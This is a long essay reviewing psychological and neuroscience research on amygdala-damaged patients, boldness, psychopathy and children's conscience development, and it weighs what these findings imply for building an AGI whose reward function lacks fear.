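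The clearest examples of fearless kindness come from people with damage to the amygdala, a pair of brain structures that help connect the sight or sound of danger to the body's reactions. One kind person with little fear is enough to refute the claim that low fear always prevents caring. Testing the weaker claim that low fear makes callousness more likely requires large samples, and psychologists have used questionnaires about boldness to do this.

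### Patient S.M.

Urbach-Wiethe disease is a rare genetic disorder that scars the skin and vocal cords and often leaves calcium deposits in the brain. The disease destroyed both amygdalae of an American woman known as S.M. in late childhood, according to Science News' *No fear*. Her intelligence, memory and language are normal, but she is very poor at fear conditioning.

*The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues, 2011) describes attempts to frighten the patient S.M. when she was 44. The researchers took her to an exotic pet shop because she had told them for years that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them. She held a snake for more than three minutes, stroked its scales and touched its tongue, and never rated her fear above 2 out of 10. A shop assistant repeatedly warned her that the larger snakes could bite, but she asked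 15 times whether she could touch one. Someone also had to stop her from touching a tarantula. When the researchers asked why she wanted to touch an animal she knew was dangerous, she said she was curious.

S.M. walked ahead of a group of strangers at a haunted house, laughed at the actors dressed as monsters, and startled one of them by poking the actor in the head. She rated her fear at 0 throughout but was excited, as she is on a roller coaster. Ten clips from frightening films had little or no effect on her, although other clips made her laugh or shout with disgust. She understood what fear was, since she remarked that most people would find the frightening clips scary. S.M. had lost most of her fear but not her arousal, so her case is a poor guide to a machine that lacks both.

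For three months, a handheld computer prompted S.M. three times a day to rate her feelings on a list of 50 emotion words. Across 156 ratings, she consistently gave the lowest possible score to "afraid", "scared", "fearful", "nervous", "guilty" and "ashamed". The low scores for guilt and shame are relevant to her conscience, and they lend some support to Byrnes's description of her as more or less lacking negative social emotions. But Feinstein and colleagues collected no diaries from healthy people, who might also seldom report guilt at random moments. The diary also doesn't show whether S.M. had done anything to feel guilty about.

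People have threatened her with a knife and with a gun, and she nearly died in an act of domestic violence. She showed no urgency in many of these situations, though she told the researchers that she had felt upset and angry. She has often been the victim of crime but has never been convicted of one. For *Altered experience of emotion following bilateral amygdala damage*, two clinical psychologists interviewed her without knowing about her condition and saw her as a resilient survivor, even a heroic one.

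The absence of callousness in these descriptions is surprising given the laboratory results. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* lists the tests on which psychopaths and people with amygdala damage fail in similar ways, including fear conditioning, sweating before a punishment, and startling more strongly when a threat is present. The review treats this overlap as perhaps the most compelling evidence that a faulty amygdala underlies psychopaths' problems with fear. If the same fault also made psychopaths callous, we would expect S.M. to be callous too.

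*Potential effects of severe bilateral amygdala damage on psychopathic personality features* (Lilienfeld, Sauvigné and colleagues, 2018) tested this inference by comparing S.M.'s answers to personality questionnaires with population norms. She reported very little fear, poor self-control and an unusually large amount of heroic behaviour. Her scores were not elevated on meanness and coldheartedness, the scales that come closest to measuring an absence of caring. Lilienfeld and colleagues concluded that even severe fearlessness may be insufficient for psychopathy, though it might still be necessary. If both are true, leaving fear out of a machine would remove one obstacle to psychopathy but would not be enough to produce it.

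Questionnaires depend on honesty and self-knowledge, and a manipulative person can claim to be warm. S.M.'s answers at least fit what else researchers know about her. Nautilus' *How Your Brain Decides What Matters* (2026) repeats a story she told them about giving her only coat and scarf to a homeless man she met one winter. The story is her own account, and giving away her only coat in winter was also imprudent, but it is hard to see what she stood to gain. The available evidence suggests that she lost nearly all of her caution and some of her restraint but kept her concern for other people.

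Studies of other patients support parts of this picture. *Amygdala Lesions Reduce Anxiety-like Behavior in a Human Benzodiazepine-Sensitive Approach–Avoidance Conflict Test* reports that a pair of German twins with similar damage showed less anxiety-like behaviour than healthy women in a task that set reward against threat, and that neither twin met the criteria for any psychiatric disorder. *Bilateral amygdala damage linked to impaired ability to predict others' fear* (Cardinale, Reber and colleagues, 2021) found that such patients were worse at predicting what would frighten other people, but their moral judgements about whether it is acceptable to frighten someone were intact.

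### The fear that S.M. kept

S.M. can still panic. In 2013 Feinstein and his colleagues had her and two other women with amygdala damage inhale air rich in carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation. Kate Yandell reports in *Scaring Those Who Have No Fear* that all three women panicked, but only three of the twelve healthy volunteers did. Before then, S.M. had not reported feeling fear since childhood.

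The 2011 paper had anticipated something like this. S.M.'s cortex can still represent a snake, and her hypothalamus and brainstem can still produce the racing heart and the urge to escape. The researchers think the lesion has in effect disconnected her cortex from those regions, so the sight of the snake no longer sets off the reaction. But a rise in carbon dioxide comes from inside the body and can probably reach the brainstem without passing through the amygdala.

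"Fearless" is therefore too strong a word for her. She lacks fear of things in the outside world, including the anticipatory fear that Lykken's theory depends on, but she still has the innate machinery that produces fear. A sceptic could argue that this machinery supports her concern for others, and nothing in the published case rules that out. But the sceptic would have to explain how a fear reaction could support her concern in everyday life when snakes, films and armed robbers all failed to trigger it.

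### The women of Namaqualand

The largest known group of people with Urbach-Wiethe disease lives in and around Namaqualand, South Africa. Researchers have found 34 patients there, out of perhaps a hundred known cases worldwide. When the neuroscientists Jack van Honk and David Terburg began studying them, they expected the patients to be like S.M. The patients were calm and good-natured, but tests showed heightened reactions to threat and high rates of anxiety.

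This may be because the disease, as brain scans showed, had damaged these patients' basolateral amygdala but spared the central-medial part. In rats, the basolateral part helps the animal learn what events mean and weigh the consequences of its choices. The central-medial part is more closely tied to fast defensive reactions such as freezing. Terburg, Morgan and colleagues (2012), in *Hypervigilance for fear after basolateral amygdala damage in humans*, tested five of the patients and found them unusually alert to signs of fear. That fits rodent research in which the basolateral part restrains innate fear. By contrast, Klumpers, Morgan and colleagues (2014), in *Impaired acquisition of classically conditioned fear-potentiated startle reflexes in humans*, found a deficit in learned fear. People with this damage had trouble learning to startle more strongly at a cue that signalled something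 unpleasant.

The South African women are not fearless, so they should not be counted as five more cases like S.M. They are useful as a test of the conditioning theory, which holds that conscience is built from learned fear. They learn fear poorly, and under this theory their strong innate fear should not help them much. Yet in moral dilemmas they refused to kill one person to save others, no matter how many others would die. The University of Cape Town Neuroscience Institute's *The curious case of the trolley problem and the basolateral amygdala* describes the study as evidence that people need the basolateral amygdala to judge actions by their outcomes. Some of the women explained that causing harm, even for the greater good, "hurts too much". Their aversion to harming people seems to have survived damage to the system that learns fear. However, the calcification gets worse over the years,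 so they may have acquired this aversion while they could still learn fear normally.

In the trust game, one player decides how much money to give a stranger, the experimenter multiplies that amount, and the stranger decides how much to give back. *Generous economic investments after basolateral amygdala damage* (van Honk, Eisenegger and colleagues, 2013) found that patients with this damage invested nearly twice as much as healthy people. The researchers checked several selfish explanations, but the patients took no unusual risks when gambling without a partner, did not expect larger returns, and did not consider people more trustworthy than healthy participants did.

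Van Honk and colleagues concluded that the patients did not give in order to profit. This excludes one motive, but it doesn't show that the patients cared about their partners. They might instead have failed to connect the decision with its results. Rosenberger, Eisenegger and colleagues (2019), in *The Human Basolateral Amygdala Is Indispensable for Social Experiential Learning*, had five patients play the game repeatedly, and the results favour this second explanation. People with this damage have difficulty learning from how generously or selfishly a partner treats them. A woman who keeps giving money to a partner who returns none of it may simply not be learning from the results.

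A later experiment removed the chance of profit. Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues (2025), in *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage*, asked five patients and 16 healthy people to choose eight people at different social distances, from someone very close to a stranger, and to decide how much money to share with each. Nearly everyone gives less as distance increases. Economists often describe the decline as

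v = V / (1 + kD)

where V is what someone would give to the closest person, D is social distance and k is the steepness of the decline. If k is 0.01, a person at distance 50 gets two-thirds of V, and if k is 0.1, a sixth. Damage to the basolateral amygdala seems to raise k more than it lowers V. As Scientific American's *How a Tiny Brain Region Guides Generosity* explains, the patients were still willing to help the people closest to them but much less willing to help distant ones. One patient was ungenerous to everybody, including her closest friend. Differences in empathy, personality or the number of people they knew did not account for the result.

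The patients gave strangers unusually large sums in the trust game and unusually small ones when sharing. In a third experiment, which began in November 2025, they squeezed a handgrip to earn money for other people without giving up any of their own. Healthy people squeeze harder for those they love, but according to Nautilus, the women with the disease squeezed just as hard for strangers. Tobias Kalenscher and van Honk think that the patients can value other people's welfare but have trouble weighing it against their own. This would explain why closeness affected them strongly when they divided money but little in the handgrip task. It explains the trust game less well, because the patients gave up their own money there too. An account that allows for giving either too much or too little is also hard to test. Elizabeth Phelps, a Harvard psychologist outside the project, finds the team's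 broader theory intriguing but not yet entirely convincing.

None of these experiments showed a general loss of concern for others. Four of the five patients in the sharing study still gave to the people closest to them. One of the women, whom Nautilus calls Maria, was raising two teenage sons and looking after two orphans who were apparently unrelated to her. Kalenscher worries that people could exploit her, much as they have exploited S.M. Unlike S.M., Maria has strong fear reactions, so he attributes her vulnerability to poor weighing of consequences.

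### Whether boldness belongs to psychopathy

Bold people are far more common than people with amygdala damage. Psychologists usually measure boldness with questionnaires. The best known is the "fearless dominance" scale, which López and colleagues gave their students. The scale measures social confidence as well as fearlessness, so a person may score high mainly because they are socially confident.

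In 2012 Joshua Miller and Donald Lynam pooled the research on this scale. They found that people who score high tend to be outgoing and emotionally stable, with less anxiety and depression than average, and are at most slightly more antisocial than other people. Miller and Lynam argued that the scale has little to do with psychopathy, because a trait so close to good mental health can hardly be a core part of a personality disorder.

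Lilienfeld, Patrick and colleagues replied the same year in *The Role of Fearless Dominance in Psychopathy*. They pointed to the classic clinical descriptions, in which the psychopath is dangerous partly because he seems poised and likeable. They argued that a trait can be healthy in itself but harmful when combined with others. Boldness may help a kind, self-controlled person become a good surgeon, but it may also help a mean, impulsive person commit fraud without looking nervous. They feared that leaving boldness out of the definition would reduce psychopathy to ordinary persistent antisocial behaviour.

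Both sides can cite Cleckley. He thought psychopaths were free of anxiety, but Schneider and colleagues note that he never made fearlessness a major diagnostic sign, and that he had in mind the absence of troublesome anxiety more than an abnormally low level of it. The Psychopathy Checklist, the interview-based rating scale that forensic psychologists use most, does not directly mention fear or anxiety. Some researchers take this to mean that fearlessness is not essential to psychopathy. Craig Neumann and colleagues reply that the Checklist's items already capture it.

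Much of this dispute is about how to use the word "psychopathy", and settling it would not help a designer learn whether fearless people care less. But it does affect how to read the research. If a questionnaire counts boldness towards psychopathy, a warm and fearless person will get a higher score by definition, so a correlation between fearlessness and the total score is very weak evidence that fearless people care less. The correlation between low fear and callousness in particular is more useful.

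In *Relations of Distinct Psychopathic Personality Traits with Anxiety and Fear*, Gillespie, Mitchell and colleagues (2015) gave 285 students a questionnaire that separated callous traits from egocentric and antisocial ones. The students also rated how anxious they generally felt, on a scale where the average score was 46. Anxiety scores were about 2 points lower for each standard deviation increase in egocentricity, and about 4.4 points higher for each standard deviation increase in antisocial traits. Callousness did not predict general anxiety, though callous students were somewhat less afraid of social situations. The evidence is limited because 87% of the students were women, the callousness scale had only four items, and general anxiety is not the same as fear of a particular danger. Even so, if low anxiety were a common route to callousness, a relationship between the two should have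 been easier to find.

### Heroes

Lykken suggested that heroes and psychopaths share a fearless temperament. In 2013 Sarah Smith, Lilienfeld and colleagues tested this directly by asking students and members of the public how often they had done things like helping a stranger in danger. Those with more fearless dominance tended to report more heroic acts, though the associations were modest. S.M.'s high heroism score fits this pattern.

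The studies of heroism cannot show that fearless people care more about others. Suppose two women see a stranger drowning and care about him equally. The one who is less afraid of the water is more likely to jump in, so a fearless group will perform more rescues even if its members are no kinder than anyone else. Some rescuers may also act for the thrill or the praise. The studies do make it unlikely that low fear regularly makes people so indifferent that they rescue others less often despite being unafraid. S.M.'s giving away her coat is in one respect better evidence of caring than a rescue, because it required generosity but no particular courage.

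### Anxious and callous people

Some people have the opposite combination: they are fearful but care little about others. Since the 1940s, clinicians have distinguished "primary" psychopaths, who have little anxiety, from "secondary" ones, who have a great deal. Lykken made an early attempt to separate the two by classing some inmates as "neurotic". In the research that Gillespie and colleagues review, secondary psychopaths have more symptoms of other serious mental disorders and more traits of borderline personality, a pattern of unstable moods and relationships. They are more likely than primary psychopaths to change during treatment, but they return to crime at about the same rate.

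Studies of young people are a better test than studies of adults. Among adults, callousness and the other interpersonal and affective features of psychopathy characterise the primary group, so some secondary psychopaths may be anxious and impulsive but less callous than their diagnosis suggests. Studies of young people avoid this problem by selecting those with strong callous-unemotional traits and then dividing them by anxiety. The anxious ones are more aggressive than the calm ones and have more conduct problems. They also pay more attention to distressing pictures, so their callousness does not seem to come from failing to notice suffering.

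A common explanation for callousness, which Stephen Porter put forward in 1996, is that some children shut down their feelings for others in response to abuse or other trauma. Such a child may have been capable of concern and stopped showing it because closeness was dangerous. If so, fear could have helped cause the callousness. This is hard to confirm because most evidence of early abuse comes from people recalling it years later.

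Some people are both anxious and callous, which shows that anxiety is not enough to make a person care. Copying human anxiety into a machine would therefore not be enough to make it kind. Such cases are weaker evidence about whether caring requires fear, because anxiety in this research usually means a general tendency to worry, which Gillespie and colleagues distinguish from fear of a specific threat. A young man who worries constantly about his future might still react weakly to the prospect of a particular punishment. The amygdala patients remain the main evidence that caring can persist without much fear.

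### From brain damage to a machine without fear

There are very few of these patients, and the same ones appear in many of the studies. The best evidence that someone can be severely fearless and still score normally for meanness comes from S.M. alone, and the South African experiments are based on about five women. Another fearless patient might turn out to be callous. S.M.'s case would still count as evidence, but the new case would suggest that her kindness depended on something other people with the same damage lack.

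Besides producing fear, the amygdala helps people learn about rewards and judge others, so patients who lose it lose several abilities together. This makes their deficits hard to interpret. For example, it is unclear whether the South African women gave less to strangers because they learn fear poorly. The abilities that survived are easier to interpret. If S.M. can still care about people after losing her fear and various other functions, losing fear alone probably would not have stopped her from caring.

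A more serious limitation is that S.M. had working amygdalae for most of her childhood. Before the disease took full effect, she had presumably felt fear, been comforted, and become attached to the people who looked after her. Her case therefore shows that concern for others can persist after fear is lost, but not that it could develop without fear.

A child who lost both amygdalae much earlier in life is a closer comparison to an AGI built without fear. *A Five-Year-Old Child With Bilateral Amygdala Loss* describes a boy who spent his first 18 months in a Chinese orphanage before an American couple adopted him. His parents said he feared neither strangers nor heights, and he sometimes smiled while pulling out clumps of his sibling's hair. He also sought out his family's company, made eye contact with his mother and was clearly glad when she returned to the room. When an unfamiliar examiner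 replaced her, he dived under a table, which suggests that he was not fearless. He had seizures and serious language delays, and his aggression fell markedly once doctors treated the seizures. Because his behavior has so many other possible causes, neither his attachment nor his cruelty is strong evidence about whether caring requires fear.

An AGI that lacked fear from the start of training would differ from all these people in how it came to be fearless. In Byrnes's division of the brain, the amygdala belongs to the Learning Subsystem. S.M. lost part of the system that learns when to be afraid, but kept the innate circuits that produce fear. A designer who left fear out of the reward function would leave the AGI's learning system intact but give it no fear to predict. The AGI would never have been frightened, so it would have no memory of fear to draw on when someone else was afraid. S.M.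 also kept the rest of the human Steering Subsystem, with whatever innate social drives it contains, whereas the AGI would have only the drives its programmers managed to write.

Her history does suggest that a designer could instead include fear early in training, let the machine form attachments, and then remove the fear. The human evidence supports this approach better than leaving fear out from the start, but nobody knows whether a machine's concern for people would survive the removal, or whether further training would gradually erode it.

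## Attachment as a second route to conscience

Children who have shown little fear since they were toddlers are better evidence than S.M. on whether a conscience can develop without much fear, because she lost hers only in late childhood. Grazyna Kochanska, a developmental psychologist at the University of Iowa, has followed several groups of children, some bold and some timid, from infancy or toddlerhood to school age. She thinks bold children can develop a good conscience, but depend more than other children on a close relationship with a parent to do so.

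### The two routes

The model, summarised in *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation* (Kochanska and Aksan, 2006), starts from the unease that most young children feel after doing something wrong. Suppose a two-year-old girl pulls the cat's tail, and her mother tells her calmly that it hurts the cat. If the girl is timid, she is already a little tense, and the mild rebuke makes her just uneasy enough to take it in. Because nobody has threatened her, she comes to think of leaving the cat alone as her own choice, which psychologists call internalising the rule. If her mother screamed at her instead, she would be more likely to resent her mother and to see the rule as something forced on her.

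The same calm explanation barely troubles a fearless boy. His mother could shout until he reacted, but Kochanska argues that he would then be angry and less willing to adopt the rule. He needs a different motive. If he enjoys his mother's company and she usually responds to what he wants, he may go along with what she wants.

Kochanska measures the relationship in two main ways. One is attachment security, which researchers often assess at about age one with a procedure called the Strange Situation. The mother briefly leaves her baby in an unfamiliar room, and when she returns, a securely attached baby typically goes to her for comfort and soon settles. The other is what Kochanska calls a mutually responsive orientation, in which parent and child cooperate readily and are often happy together. Observers rate it while the two play, have a snack or do chores.

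Kochanska's *Pathways to conscience* also examines how a responsive relationship with the mother leads to a conscience. Such a relationship predicted a child's guilt directly. It predicted good conduct indirectly, through how much the child enjoyed being with her and how willingly the child did as she asked. The role of enjoyment is some evidence against the idea that such a child is only anxious about losing approval. Wanting to please a parent one likes is close to what Byrnes calls Approval Reward.

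### Testing the model

Kochanska (1995), in *Children's Temperament, Mothers' Discipline, and Security of Attachment*, tested the model on 103 toddlers aged 26 to 41 months. Her team measured fearfulness from mothers' reports and by watching how the children reacted to unfamiliar and slightly threatening things. The more fearful toddlers had internalised rules better on several measures, as the conditioning theory would predict. Among them, those whose mothers used gentle discipline did best, while among the relatively fearless toddlers, those with a secure attachment did best.

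All of those measurements came from the same period, so they could not show that the relationship came before the conscience. Kochanska (1997), in *Multiple Pathways to Conscience for Children With Different Temperaments*, therefore tested 99 of the children again at about four and 90 at about five. One test was a guessing game, which Bower (1997) describes in *Conscience grows on temperamental ground*. An experimenter hid three animals under pieces of cloth and told the child to identify them by touch, using one finger and without peeking. She explained what cheating was and why it mattered, then left the child alone for three minutes. The children also said what they would do in moral dilemmas, such as whether they would help a bully's victim or ignore the bullying.

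For children who had been fearless as toddlers, a secure and responsive relationship with their mother predicted a stronger conscience at both four and five. For fearful children, gentle discipline predicted a stronger conscience at four, but the evidence for the model as a whole was weaker at five. Kochanska told Bower that other children and teachers probably start to have more influence around that age.

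The guessing game measures restraint better than caring, since peeking under a cloth hurts nobody. A boy who wanted his mother to be proud of him might resist cheating and still not mind much if another child cried. The dilemma about the bully comes closer to measuring concern for others, but a four-year-old can know the right answer without feeling anything for the victim.

Kochanska and Don Fowles, whose theory of weak inhibition in psychopaths drew on their sweat responses, repeated the analysis with sweating as the measure of fear. Kochanska and Aksan report that gentle discipline predicted conscience in children who sweated more in response to emotional material, while attachment security predicted it in those who sweated less. Low sweating before a shock is also the best-supported finding about psychopathic offenders, but the same trait in a small child evidently does not rule out a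 conscience.

In *Children's Fearfulness as a Moderator of Parenting in Early Socialization*, Kochanska, Aksan and Joy (2007) found the same pattern for fearless children in two further samples of about a hundred families each. In one sample, a good relationship with the mother predicted how these children saw themselves morally, and in the other it predicted how willingly they cooperated and whether they kept rules unsupervised. But the pattern appeared only when fearfulness and the relationship were measured in the second year of life, and the researchers found nothing similar for fathers.

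### How large the difference is

The newest test, *Considering heterogeneity within negative emotionality can inform the distinction* (Kim and Kochanska, 2024), gives the clearest idea of the size of the effect. It began with 200 Midwestern families. When the children were 16 months old, an experimenter faced each child for ten seconds in each of a series of odd masks, while observers rated the child's signs of fear. When the children were three, observers rated their relationship with each parent as the two played and ate together.

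At four and a half, the children had two chances to break rules. In one, the parent left the child alone for eight minutes near a shelf of very attractive, forbidden toys. The other was a version of the guessing game, with stuffed animals under scarves and a prize for guessing correctly. The children were supposed to use only one fingertip, and those who followed this rule had no real chance of winning. Afterwards the experimenter pretended she had hidden the wrong animals and let every child win an easier round.

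For mothers, the researchers' model gives the change in rule-breaking for each extra point of relationship quality as

−0.23 + 0.23F

where F is the child's fear score, with 0 as the average. (This holds the child's proneness to anger at its average, since anger also affected the results.) For a child one standard deviation less fearful than average, F is −0.86, and the expression comes to about −0.43. For an equally fearful child it comes to about −0.03. Put another way, among fearless children, a relationship one standard deviation better went with rather more than 0.4 of a standard deviation less rule-breaking. Among fearful children it made almost no difference.

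Fearless children broke more rules than fearful ones when their relationship with their mother was well below average, but fewer when it was even slightly better than average. This result goes further than Lykken's concession that warm parents can sometimes make up for low fear. Fearfulness by itself had almost no correlation with rule-breaking (0.06), so low fear alone was not a risk in these families.

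The measure of the relationship is partly circular, because a third of it was the child's own responsiveness to the parent. A child who readily does what pleases his mother at three will probably also keep her rules at four and a half, whatever the cause. But this overlap would not explain why the link appeared in fearless children and not in fearful ones. The earlier studies also used attachment security, which depends less directly on obedience.

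### When the toy breaks

Kochanska's group has also studied what happens to children who do not seem bothered after doing damage. *Developmental trajectory from early responses to transgressions to future antisocial behavior* (Kim, Kochanska and colleagues, 2013) used a staged accident. An experimenter gave a toddler a toy that she had rigged to fall apart, explained that it was special to her, and asked the child to be very careful with it. When it fell apart in the child's hands, she said "Oh, my" and sat quietly for a minute before asking what had happened and who did it. Then she left the room, returned with an intact copy, and assured the child that it had not been their fault.

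Observers recorded whether the child looked away, squirmed or grimaced, and how troubled he seemed overall. They combined these signs into a score for "tense discomfort" and separately scored attempts to put the toy back together. The researchers avoided calling the discomfort guilt, because toddlers' guilt, shame and embarrassment are hard to tell apart.

The first sample had 102 two-parent families. The researchers assessed attachment at 15 months, staged the accidents at 38 months, and asked the parents about antisocial behaviour when the children were about six and a half and eight. The questionnaires covered defiance, bullying and lying, as well as callousness, such as seeming cold or thinking other people's feelings unimportant.

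Among children insecurely attached to their mother, a discomfort score one standard deviation lower predicted an antisocial score about a third of a standard deviation higher. Among those insecurely attached to their father, the difference was about half a standard deviation. Among securely attached children, lower discomfort did not predict higher antisocial scores.

The second sample, 186 mothers and their toddlers, was poorer and more ethnically mixed. The researchers rated how responsive the mother was instead of testing attachment, and followed the children for only ten months. The result was similar. Among children with relatively unresponsive mothers, those one standard deviation lower in discomfort scored nearly three points higher on a behaviour-problem scale with an average score of about six. Among children with relatively responsive mothers, the difference was about a quarter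 of a point.

Low discomfort after an accident differs from low fear, though Kochanska and Aksan report that fearful toddlers show more of this discomfort. The result therefore bears on a slightly different part of the conditioning theory, the claim that unease about one's misdeeds keeps people honest. If that is right, children who feel little unease should get into trouble whoever raises them. In both samples, they did so only when the relationship was poor.

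In the first sample, the parents' behaviour helped to explain why. Parents put more pressure on the children who had seemed unconcerned, and in insecure relationships this pressure was followed by more antisocial behaviour. Physical force was very rare in the laboratory, so "pressure" mostly meant firm or insistent instructions. *Early Attachment Organization Moderates the Parent-Child Mutually Coercive Pathway* (Kochanska, Barry and colleagues, 2009) had already described a similar sequence, in which forceful discipline leads to resentment and then to antisocial conduct, and reported that secure attachment interrupts it. That study followed 101 families, probably mostly the same ones, so it may not be independent confirmation. Still, both analyses suggest that some of the harm attributed to a fearless temperament comes from how adults react to it.

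Two other findings make tense discomfort look less like a conscience. Toddlers who were insecurely attached to their mother showed more of it than securely attached toddlers, perhaps because they worried more about how the adults would react. Attempts to mend the toy, which look more like making amends, predicted nothing in either sample. Toddlers may try to fix a toy because they feel sorry for its owner or because they enjoy fixing things.

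### Self-control without fear

Effortful control, the ability to hold back deliberately from what one is inclined to do, can also stop a child from reaching for a forbidden toy. Kochanska and Aksan distinguish it from fearfulness, which slows a child down involuntarily. Effortful control begins to develop early in the second year. Psychologists test it with tasks that require a child to move slowly, wait, or suppress the obvious response and make a different one.

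In Kochanska's samples, effortful control and fearfulness both predicted whether children kept rules when alone, but effortful control was the stronger predictor. Fearfulness mattered more for guilt. Kochanska and Aksan also analysed two parts of conscience together, distress after wrongdoing and good behaviour when unsupervised. Two moderately correlated factors fitted the data better than one, so a child can be fairly good at keeping rules without being especially troubled after breaking one.

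This suggests that strong self-control could compensate for weak fear. Researchers who followed guilt and effortful control in two samples of young children found that effortful control predicted disruptive behaviour only among children who were not very prone to guilt. These children seemed to need self-control to behave well, while those who felt guilty easily behaved well whether or not they had much of it.

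Secure attachment may also help children develop effortful control. Children who are securely attached to their mothers tend to have better effortful control later and, through it, more regard for rules, although security with fathers does not show the same link. But effortful control is only an ability, and a swindler who befriends an old man for two years before asking for his savings needs a great deal of it. A child also needs a reason to use it for other people's benefit, and in Kochanska's account of fearless children, that reason comes from the relationship with the parent.

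### Fathers, strict mothers and weak averages

The results for fathers are inconsistent. The 2007 study found that a good relationship with the father had no special benefit for fearless children. Kim and Kochanska found the same in 2024, even though they measured mothers and fathers in the same way. Yet in the staged accidents, security with the father protected unconcerned children at least as well as security with the mother did. *Early moral conscience development* (Day, 2021), a master's thesis on 59 Canadian fathers and their young children, found that a mutually responsive relationship with the father did not predict conscience, whatever the child's level of fear. But among children low in fear, those whose fathers described themselves as authoritative, meaning warm and firm, had a stronger conscience.

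With 59 pairs, Day's study could easily have missed a modest effect. The absence of an effect in Kim and Kochanska's study is harder to explain away, since the estimate for fathers was slightly in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Perhaps mothers in these families did more of the daily teaching of rules. Whatever the reason, the evidence supports a claim about fearless children and their mothers more firmly than a general claim about attachment.

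Another result fits the model less well. *The Moderating Effects of Parenting Styles in the Association Between Behavioral Inhibition* (Cornell and Frick, 2007) studied 87 children whom preschool teachers had picked out as the most or least inhibited in their classes. Mothers rated the inhibited children higher on both guilt and empathy, whatever their parenting style. Among the uninhibited children, those with authoritarian mothers showed more guilt, not less, and those whose mothers disciplined them inconsistently showed less guilt and less empathy.

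On Kochanska's model, a strict mother should make a fearless child resentful. Cornell and Frick considered an alternative, that fearless children need firmer parenting to get the child's attention, and their result for guilt supports it. This evidence is weakened because the mothers reported both their own parenting and their child's feelings. A mother who insists on obedience may also insist on apologies and mistake them for remorse. But the lower empathy of uninhibited children counts against the view that fear matters only for restraint.

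*The parent–child relationship and child shame and guilt* (van Eickels, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 65 samples with more than 19,000 participants and found a weak average correlation, 0.14, between a positive relationship with parents and adaptive guilt, the kind that helps people behave better. The relationship therefore accounts for about 2% of the differences between people in adaptive guilt. The participants' average age was 15, much older than Kochanska's children. A weak average is what we would expect if the relationship with parents matters mainly for fearless children, but it is equally compatible with that relationship not mattering much for anyone.

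Fanti, Mavrommatis and colleagues (2023), in *Fearlessness as an Underlying Mechanism Leading to Conduct Problems*, found that warm parenting did not mediate the link between fearlessness and later conduct problems. Mediation would mean that fearless children misbehave because their parents become less warm towards them. The finding does not contradict Kochanska's claim that warmth changes how much fearlessness matters, which could be true with or without mediation.

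### Low fear and low affection together

Kochanska asks what parents can do with a fearless child. According to a related theory, the Sensitivity to Threat and Affiliative Reward (STAR) model, fearless children who become callous also get little pleasure from being close to other people.

*Identifying prospective temperament predictors of callous-unemotional traits using machine learning* (Broussard, Vogel and colleagues, 2026) explains how each part of the model is supposed to work. A child with little fear learns less from signs that his behaviour has done harm, including punishment and other people's distress or anger. A child with little interest in affection starts fewer friendly exchanges and enjoys them less, so he gets less practice in the relationships where caring develops. Low fear mainly weakens conscience and rule-keeping, while low interest in affection mainly weakens empathy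 and kindness.

The model is easier to test if one writes it as an equation:

C = a + b₁T + b₂A + b₃TA

Here C is the child's level of callous-unemotional traits, T is how fearless the child is, and A is how unaffiliative the child is, each with an average of 0. An extra unit of fearlessness raises callousness by b₁ + b₃A. If b₃ is zero, fearlessness raises callousness equally in affectionate and cold children. If b₃ is positive, it raises callousness more in cold children, and might not raise it at all in a sufficiently affectionate child, whose A is well below zero.

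In *A Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Test of the Low Sensitivity to Threat*, the largest test among the preschool studies, Domínguez-Álvarez, Romero and colleagues (2021) used reports on 2,467 Spanish children with an average age of just over four. They found that fearlessness and low affiliation were each associated with more callous-unemotional traits, and that the two interacted as the model predicts. The results held when teachers described the child's temperament and parents described the callousness, or the reverse, so they do not depend on one adult's general opinion of a child. The results applied only to callous-unemotional traits, not to deceitfulness or a need for stimulation.

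In this sample, fearlessness had its own link with callousness, so affection did not simply replace fear. An unaffectionate child could also be callous without being especially fearless. But the link between fearlessness and callousness was weakest in the most affectionate children, which agrees with Kochanska. In *A Unique Path to Callous-Unemotional Traits for Children who are Temperamentally Fearless*, Goffin, Boldt and colleagues (2017) followed children from age 2 to 12 and likewise identified a route to callousness that combined two traits, fearlessness and a lack of concern about their own transgressions.

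The findings about fear are less consistent than those about affection. Some of the earlier studies that Broussard and colleagues review found no direct link between low fear and callousness, and others found that more fearful children were more callous. The results may differ because the studies tested children of different ages or measured fear differently. Low affiliation has predicted callousness whether observers measured it by eye contact, affectionate signals or copying of other people. It also predicts later callousness more strongly than callousness predicts later low affiliation.

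This does not show that affection matters more than fear, because the measures of affection and fear overlap with the outcome measure to different degrees. A child who shows little affection at two will often seem cold to his parents at four, and seeming cold is part of what the callousness questionnaire measures. But another item, "does not care if s/he is in trouble", describes a fearless child quite well even if he is kind, so some of the overlap favours fear.

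Children who already show callous traits may still benefit from a good relationship with a parent. The *Annual Research Review* on early conduct problems describes a study of young children by Kochanska and others. Among children with high levels of these traits, those who had a more responsive relationship with their mother, or shared more good moods with their father, later had fewer conduct problems. The relationship made no such difference among children with lower levels of the traits. Fewer conduct problems could mean better restraint without more caring, but they are at least a sign that callous children are not indifferent to everybody.

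### Low fear is still some fear

All of these children had some fear. A toddler who laughs at a mask may be terrified of the vacuum cleaner, and "fearless" in this research usually means less fearful than the other children in the study. Fearfulness also changes a good deal in early childhood. Kochanska and Aksan report correlations of about 0.2 to 0.4 from one assessment to the next, so a child who is bold at two may be only average at four. Some of the fearless children with good consciences could have developed them partly through ordinary anxiety that appeared later.

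Kim and Kochanska's equation predicts that the relationship would matter even more for a child far less fearful than any they tested. But a straight line that fits ordinary toddlers may not hold for a child with no fear at all, because something that both routes require might disappear below a certain level of fear.

Attachment itself may depend on fear. The Strange Situation test makes a baby uneasy to see whether he uses his mother for comfort. A baby who was never uneasy would not need comfort, and might not learn to value the person who gives it. This does not seem to be a problem within the normal range of fearfulness. In *Mother-Child Relationship, Child Fearfulness, and Emerging Attachment*, Kochanska reports that fearful and fearless infants were equally likely to be securely attached. Fearfulness did affect how upset they became during the test and, if they were insecure, whether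 they clung to their mother or avoided her. A mutually responsive relationship depends more on shared enjoyment than on comfort, so it may be a better candidate for a route without fear, though whether a machine could have anything like it is a separate question.

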